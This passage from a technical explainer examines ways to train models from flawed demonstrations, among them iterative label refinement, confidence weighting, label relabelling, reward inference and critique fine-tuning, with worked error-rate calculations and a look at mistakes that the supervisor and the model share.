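The comparator can change the error rate only when one answer is right and the other wrong. If it picks the right one in a share c of those pairs, the error rate after replacement is

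ε′ = b + (1 − c)·(u + v)

This is lower than ε when (1 − c)·(u + v) < u, or

c > v/(u + v)

Ye and colleagues state that the data improve as long as the comparator chooses the better answer more than half the time. This follows from the inequality if the alternatives are at least as accurate as the demonstrations, because v is then no larger than u. If the alternatives are less accurate, the comparator has to be right more often than that.

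Suppose 40% of demonstrations and 30% of alternatives are wrong, and the comparator is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of prompts, only the demonstration is wrong on 28%, and only the alternative on 18%. The new error rate is

ε′ = 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.258

The dataset has fewer errors than either source. If the sources had the same error rates but their mistakes overlapped more, the comparator would remove far fewer errors.

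| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers wrong (b) | 12% | 28% |
| Only the demonstration wrong (u) | 28% | 12% |
| Only the alternative wrong (v) | 18% | 2% |
| Comparator accuracy needed to improve the data | 39% | 14% |
| Error rate after replacement, c = 70% | 25.8% | 32.2% |
| Error rate after replacement, c = 100% | 12% | 28% |

When most errors are shared, even a poor comparator improves the data, but a perfect one still leaves 28% of the demonstrations wrong. Some of these errors never reach the comparator. In the GSM8K experiments, it received a pair only if the two final answers differed, so a wrong answer that appeared in both stayed in the dataset.

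These figures assume one round with no limit on replacements. With independent errors, the comparator would replace answers on 25% of prompts, counting only pairs with exactly one right answer. If the developer could replace answers on only 15% of prompts, chosen at random from that 25%, the error rate would fall to about 31.5% in the first round.

Replacing everything without a comparator would give an error rate of 30% in this example, so something else must explain the decline in the experiments. Ye and colleagues suggest model collapse, a loss of quality that occurs when models train repeatedly on their own unselected output. The alternatives may also have been less accurate than expected, because each came from a model trained on half the data. The formula also treats all errors alike, but the next model may learn a model's habitual mistakes more easily than a supervisor's scattered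 ones, even if there are fewer of them.

A developer can estimate these quantities before replacing anything. Suppose an expert checks both answers to 200 prompts. If errors are independent, about 92 of the pairs should contain one right answer and one wrong one. If the comparator picks the right answer in 70% of those pairs, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so its accuracy would be clearly above the 39% it needs.

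### Comparisons by people with little time

To test ILR with human errors, Ye and colleagues recruited online workers to answer 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a set of general requests. The workers had one to two minutes per answer and could not search for information. Workers then made two rounds of 1,000 comparisons for each method, spending 30 seconds to a minute per comparison.

When asked to explain a random forest, one worker described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker preferred the model's explanation, that it is a machine learning method based on many decision trees. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions.

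ILR improved steadily over the two rounds and ended ahead of DPO. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a strong penalty it improved slowly. This test is slightly unfair to some versions of DPO, because Ye and colleagues collected comparisons of answers from models trained with β = 0.1 and reused them for versions with other values of β. In the second round, those versions learned from comparisons of another model's answers.

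The study is better evidence about short, hurried demonstrations than about wrong ones. GPT-4o scored the trained models by comparing their answers with reference answers, and the human answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's, so some of the improvement may be in length and detail. The results resembled the simulation with reliable comparisons, so the workers probably found these answers fairly easy to judge. The workers chose fewer model answers in the second round, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have become harder to judge or may not have been reliably better.

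### Spreading a few scores over many demonstrations

Before researchers applied these ideas to language models, those working on control tasks had asked how to use scores for only some of the demonstrations. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, split the data into optimal and non-optimal behaviour, much as the earlier mixture separates right answers from wrong ones, with α as the optimal share. A confidence score r(y) is the probability that demonstration y came from the optimal part, q_opt. By Bayes' rule,

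q_opt(y) = r(y)·q(y)/α

Weighting each demonstration by r/α therefore lets the mixed dataset substitute for an optimal one. The average score is an estimate of α. If α is one third, a demonstration scored 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and one scored 0.1 gets 0.3. Using these weights in SFT would be a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues scored 20% of the data, trained a classifier to predict scores for the rest, and then weighted all the data by score. Their other method, which doesn't use a classifier, mixes the learner's behaviour with the non-optimal behaviour and trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole dataset. They tested both methods on simulated robot tasks, where a third of the data came from a well-trained controller and the rest from two earlier versions of it. Both did much better than imitation without scores, and better than using only the scored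 data.

These experiments used a trained classifier to simulate human scorers. Adding random noise to its scores did little harm, but random noise is the easiest kind to average out. A person who consistently overrates one kind of mistake would teach the classifier to overrate it throughout the data.

Predicted feedback also becomes less reliable further from the examples that people judged. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model of a person's feedback and uses it to adjust a robot's actions repeatedly without asking the person again. Each adjustment moves the actions further from those the person saw, and the errors compound. The paper's remedies are collecting new feedback or limiting how far the actions can move.

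*PerSPL* (2026) learns different users' preferences by using a few labelled comparisons to predict labels for unlabelled ones. It adjusts its confidence using only the labelled comparisons, and it restarts the reward model from random parameters in each round. As with ILR, restarting prevents earlier errors from carrying over through the model's parameters, but they can still carry over through the predicted labels.

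### Using a small checked subset

A few reliable labels can correct a much larger set of unreliable ones if they reveal how often the unreliable ones are wrong. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, applied this to yes-or-no classification. A language model first sorts unlabelled examples into a "yes" pile and a "no" pile. Suppose 80% of the first pile and 30% of the second are truly positive. If positives look alike in both piles, and so do negatives, then

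positive examples = 1.4 × ("yes" pile) − 0.4 × ("no" pile)

The share of true positives on the right is 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 1, and the share of negatives is 1.4 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0. A similar combination isolates the negatives. The method trains a classifier on these combinations, relabels all the examples and repeats. The negative terms can cause overfitting, so Asano and colleagues limit them.

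The researchers used only 50 correct labels to estimate the shares in the two piles, so the estimates are rough. If 25 of the labels fell in the "yes" pile, the 80% estimate for that pile would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Accuracy still rose over repeated rounds on three hard tasks involving social media posts, patents and molecules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve when they reviewed their own labels on such tasks, which the paper attributes to a lack of the necessary knowledge.

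Another task was to judge whether replies to questions were safe, which is close to labelling demonstrations as right or wrong. But the formula assumes the errors in each pile are typical. If the language model puts every negative of one kind in the "yes" pile, those negatives won't look like the ones in the "no" pile, and the subtraction won't remove them.

Systematic errors are easier to handle with a dataset that pairs flawed behaviour with its true purpose. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a goal and a kind of error, much as the data with 70% A and 30% B fit either answer being right. They collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour.

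This approach could in principle correct an error that every demonstrator makes. If annotators habitually leave DISTINCT out of database queries, a model trained on checked questions could learn what the incomplete queries were meant to do. Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including robot control, and found that it worked even with very poor demonstrations, as long as they still contained information about the goal. The method requires that people make the same kinds of mistakes after training as in the checked tasks, so annotators with different habits might require a new checked set.

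### Learning from written critiques

A critique tells the model more than a score because it can explain what went wrong. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, place the prompt x and a possibly wrong answer y in the model's input and train the model to write a critique k:

L = −E[log π(k|x, y)]

If the answer y to 7 × 8 is "54", the critique might be that 7 × 7 is 49 and adding another 7 gives 56. Training raises the probability of the critique but not of "54", so an answer that would have been a harmful demonstration becomes useful input. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the critiques, and they report scores 4–10% higher than SFT on six mathematics benchmarks.

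*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) tests the value of explaining a language model agent's mistakes separately from the value of showing it correct actions. An expert critiques and corrects mistakes in the agent's own attempts at a task. Training on the critiques and corrections together beat training on correct expert actions in all eight settings, by 8.4% on average. Training only on critiques of the mistaken turns also consistently beat training only on the corrected actions.

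Bad critiques can be worse than no substantive critique. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compared specific, generic and irrelevant critiques on about 10,000 training examples. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, specific critiques led to scores 5 points higher than generic ones, while irrelevant critiques lowered the score from 26.7% to 18.3%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, irrelevant critiques lowered the score by only 1.1 points, or about a third of a problem, which is too little to mean much.

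*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques in simulated control tasks. A program critiqued each action, describing what it contributed to the task, whether it was good and how to correct it. The researchers trained a language model to predict these critiques from all the demonstrations, good and bad. They then trained the controller to choose actions whose predicted critiques resembled those of an expert's actions.

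On a task of putting a lid on a box, the success rate was 54.8% with ordinary imitation, 63.6% with critiques reduced to a single score, and 80.4% with full critiques. Replacing the critiques' sentences with category labels gave 82.0%, so the additional detail clearly helped, but the natural language may not have. When the critiques came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, instead of the program, the success rate was 55.2%, about the same as with randomly shuffled critiques. o4-mini agreed with the program on whether an action was good only 46.1% of the time.

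Yang and colleagues also tested the method without a clean set of expert demonstrations, using the critiques to select training data. When only 32.9% of the selected data came from experts, success on the box task was 71.3% with critiques and 50.0% with ordinary imitation. On a block-sweeping task, the method scored 18.7 points higher than ordinary imitation on the worst data but 6.7 points lower on the best.

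Training a good critic can itself require a lot of data. *DeepCritic* (2025) trains one on about 4,500 initial critiques, then uses reinforcement learning on either 40,700 human-labeled examples or 14,200 automatically labeled ones. The automatic labels come from repeated completions after each step, as in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, so they depend on a correct answer key.

### Mistakes that the supervisor and the model share

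| Method | Outside feedback | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| ILR (Ye and colleagues) | Up to one comparison per prompt in each round | Wrong answers in both the demonstration and the alternative, or ones that the comparator prefers |
| Confidence weighting (Wu and colleagues) | Scores for 20% of the data | Kinds of mistake that the scorer overrates |
| Repeated relabelling (Asano and colleagues) | 50 correct labels | Errors concentrated in one kind of example |
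| Reward inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Behaviour on tasks with known rewards | Kinds of mistake absent from those tasks |
| Critique fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | A critique of each answer | Mistakes that the critic accepts |

More feedback from the same source won't remove these blind spots. In the simulations by Ye and colleagues, the demonstrator and the comparator were copies of the same small model, so a misunderstanding that produced a wrong demonstration could also make the comparator prefer that demonstration. A different model may help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A stronger model costs more and can introduce its own mistakes.

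A developer can learn more from checking a small random sample of demonstrations against an independent source than from thousands of comparisons by a supervisor who shares the error. If a shared error affects 5% of demonstrations, a reliable check of 50 random ones has a 92% chance of finding at least one case. If it affects 1%, the chance is 39%. Once a developer recognises a pattern such as the missing DISTINCT, a program can often search for it in the rest of the data.

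The reviewer must be able to recognise the error. If a reviewer caught only 24.5% of errors, as Zhu and Choi's language model did, a check of 50 demonstrations would have only a 46% chance of finding an error that affects 5% of demonstrations. A reviewer who believed the wrong answer would not find the error however many demonstrations they checked.
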